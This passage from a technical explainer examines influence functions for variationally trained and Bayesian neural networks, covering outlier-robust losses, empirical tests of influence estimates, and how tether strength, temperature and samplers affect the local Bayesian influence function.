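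For example, let θ be the logarithm of the expected number of events per hour. An hour with y events has loss e^θ − yθ, up to a constant. If the data are one hour with one event and the prior is flat, the best Gaussian has mean −0.5 and variance 1. The table shows how fast the mean rises when we give weight to a new hour with two events.

| Calculation | Data: 1 hour, 1 event | Data: 100 hours, 100 events |
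|---|---|---|
| Influence function at the minimum | 1 | 0.0100 |
| MPE | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Refitting Q | 2 | 0.0101 |
| Exact posterior mean | 2.29 | 0.0101 |

The MPE misses half of the change in Q with little data, and about 1% with a hundred times as much. But a large training set doesn't guarantee a small error in a network, because some parameter directions may depend on only a few examples.

### Outliers

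Variational training doesn't by itself limit the influence of bad data. *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (Futami, Sato and Sugiyama, 2017) derives the influence of a new example on the fitted Q. For regression networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the influence on the weights grows without limit as either the input or the target becomes more extreme. With tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, only extreme targets have unbounded influence.

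An unbounded derivative doesn't always mean an unbounded effect. In the three-point regression, the fitted line has a slope of 1.429. The influence of a new point on the slope is −10.2 if the point is at (10, 0) and −1,020 if it is at (100, 0). Yet fully adding either point can't push the slope below zero, because the point also adds a lot of curvature. Increasing the third point's target, for example from 5 to 5,000, does raise the slope without limit as the target grows.

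Futami and colleagues reduce the effect of outliers by changing the loss. One version weights each example's gradient by a small power of the probability that the model gives it. With a power of 0.1, an example with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ gets 0.01.

They used the influence formula, without retraining, to estimate the effect of flipping one training label on a small classifier of brain recordings. On average, the new loss made the change in test log-likelihood 50 times smaller with ReLU units and nearly seven times smaller with tanh units. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on a contaminated power-plant dataset. When 20% of the examples were outliers, the prediction error of ordinary variational training rose from 4.41 to 9.97, while the error with the new loss rose only from 4.37 to 4.41. Ordinary variational training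 with a noise model that expects occasional large errors did almost as well, at 4.56. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more in this experiment than learning a distribution did.

### Influence estimates for Bayesian networks

Epifano and colleagues tested whether influence estimates are more accurate for networks trained variationally. Their Bayesian network learned a mean and a variance for each weight and passed both through the layers instead of sampling. On the Iris dataset, its influence estimates had a higher rank correlation with the results of retraining than those for ordinary networks, with or without weight decay, in almost every configuration. They suggest that averaging over weights and the penalty in the variational objective both helped.

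The advantage disappeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian network did no better than the other large networks. On Iris, Epifano and colleagues report a statistical test that found no significant differences, although they call the improvement significant. The test also seems to have compared network sizes rather than types. The study used the standard influence formula throughout, so it tests whether variational training produces networks that suit this formula, not whether using the learned variances improves the influence estimates.

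They also found no support for the idea that strong curvature makes influence estimates fail. They write in the text that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grew significantly with network size, but report no significant difference in a figure caption. Either way, the estimates didn't become less accurate as the networks grew. However, the largest eigenvalue measures curvature only in the most sharply curved direction, so this result doesn't rule out errors in flat directions.

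### One Gaussian and many training runs

A Gaussian around one solution misses any influence that comes from differences between solutions. Suppose two separate runs each produce a Gaussian, and within each Gaussian the covariance between an example's loss and a query's loss is 0.02. The average losses on the example and the query are 1 and 0.5 in the first Gaussian, and 3 and 0.7 in the second. If both Gaussians have a probability of ½, the differences between their averages raise the covariance from 0.02 to 0.12.

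One could therefore fit Q several times and combine the results, but a handful of runs gives a very noisy estimate of the differences between solutions. These differences also reflect how the posterior would shift probability from one solution to another, whereas retraining might still reach each solution equally often. Computing the influences within each Gaussian and then averaging them avoids both problems but leaves out the shift between solutions.

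A single solution is enough for the local method of Kreer and colleagues, which is meant for studying one trained network, but predicting what a new training run would produce requires more than one.

### Temperature and tether strength

The local Bayesian influence function (BIF) depends on γ, the strength of the tether that holds the sampled parameters near the trained ones. The earlier examples A and B have gradients of 10 and 1 along directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, respectively. For a query with a gradient of 1 along both directions, the sizes of their influences are 10/(100 + γ) and 1/(1 + γ).

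| Tether γ | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

B has ten times A's influence without a tether, but a fifth of A's influence with a strong one. Each ranking is correct for its own local posterior. Raising the temperature, which weakens the data term, affects the ranking in the same way as strengthening the tether, as long as the loss is bowl-shaped.

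Temperature can also change the ranking without a tether if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. In the earlier hinge-loss example, Q had a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so 31% of its draws fell below 1, where the loss has a slope. Making κ a hundred times larger would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, so almost no draws would fall below 1. The example's sensitivity would then be practically zero, and rescaling couldn't restore it.

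Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and tether strength help define the local posterior and that there is no rigorous way to choose them. They report that their method's LDS was stable over a wide range of settings, which is reassuring only about the ranking on those tasks. Classical influence functions require a similar choice of damping, which changes their rankings in the same way.

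### Samplers that miss their target

Even with these settings fixed, a random walk may not sample the intended distribution. Suppose the local posterior has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another, and the walk uses a step size of 0.001. In the steep direction, the steps are too large, so the variance settles about a third above its correct value. In the flat direction, the walk starts at the trained parameters and spreads out slowly, so its variance reaches only about 10% of the correct value after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. The estimates would then exaggerate influence through the steep direction and understate it through the flat one.

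A tether of 100 would let the sampler cover the flat direction within 100 steps, but only because it would change the target distribution, reducing the correct variance in that direction to about a hundredth of its previous value.

A neural network's posterior can be harder to sample than one with a bowl-shaped loss. For example, the loss θ₁²θ₂² is zero along the two lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0. The curvature along θ₂ is zero where θ₁ = 0 but 200 where θ₁ = 10, so no single step size works well along the whole line θ₂ = 0. Kreer and colleagues cite Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) to warn that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold in such degenerate landscapes, which could bias the influence estimates.

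They reply that more draws can reduce a sampler's error but not EK-FAC's structural errors. This is true only if the walk eventually reaches its target distribution. Running several walks helps to reveal random error, but walks that all start from the same trained network can agree because none has moved far enough from it.
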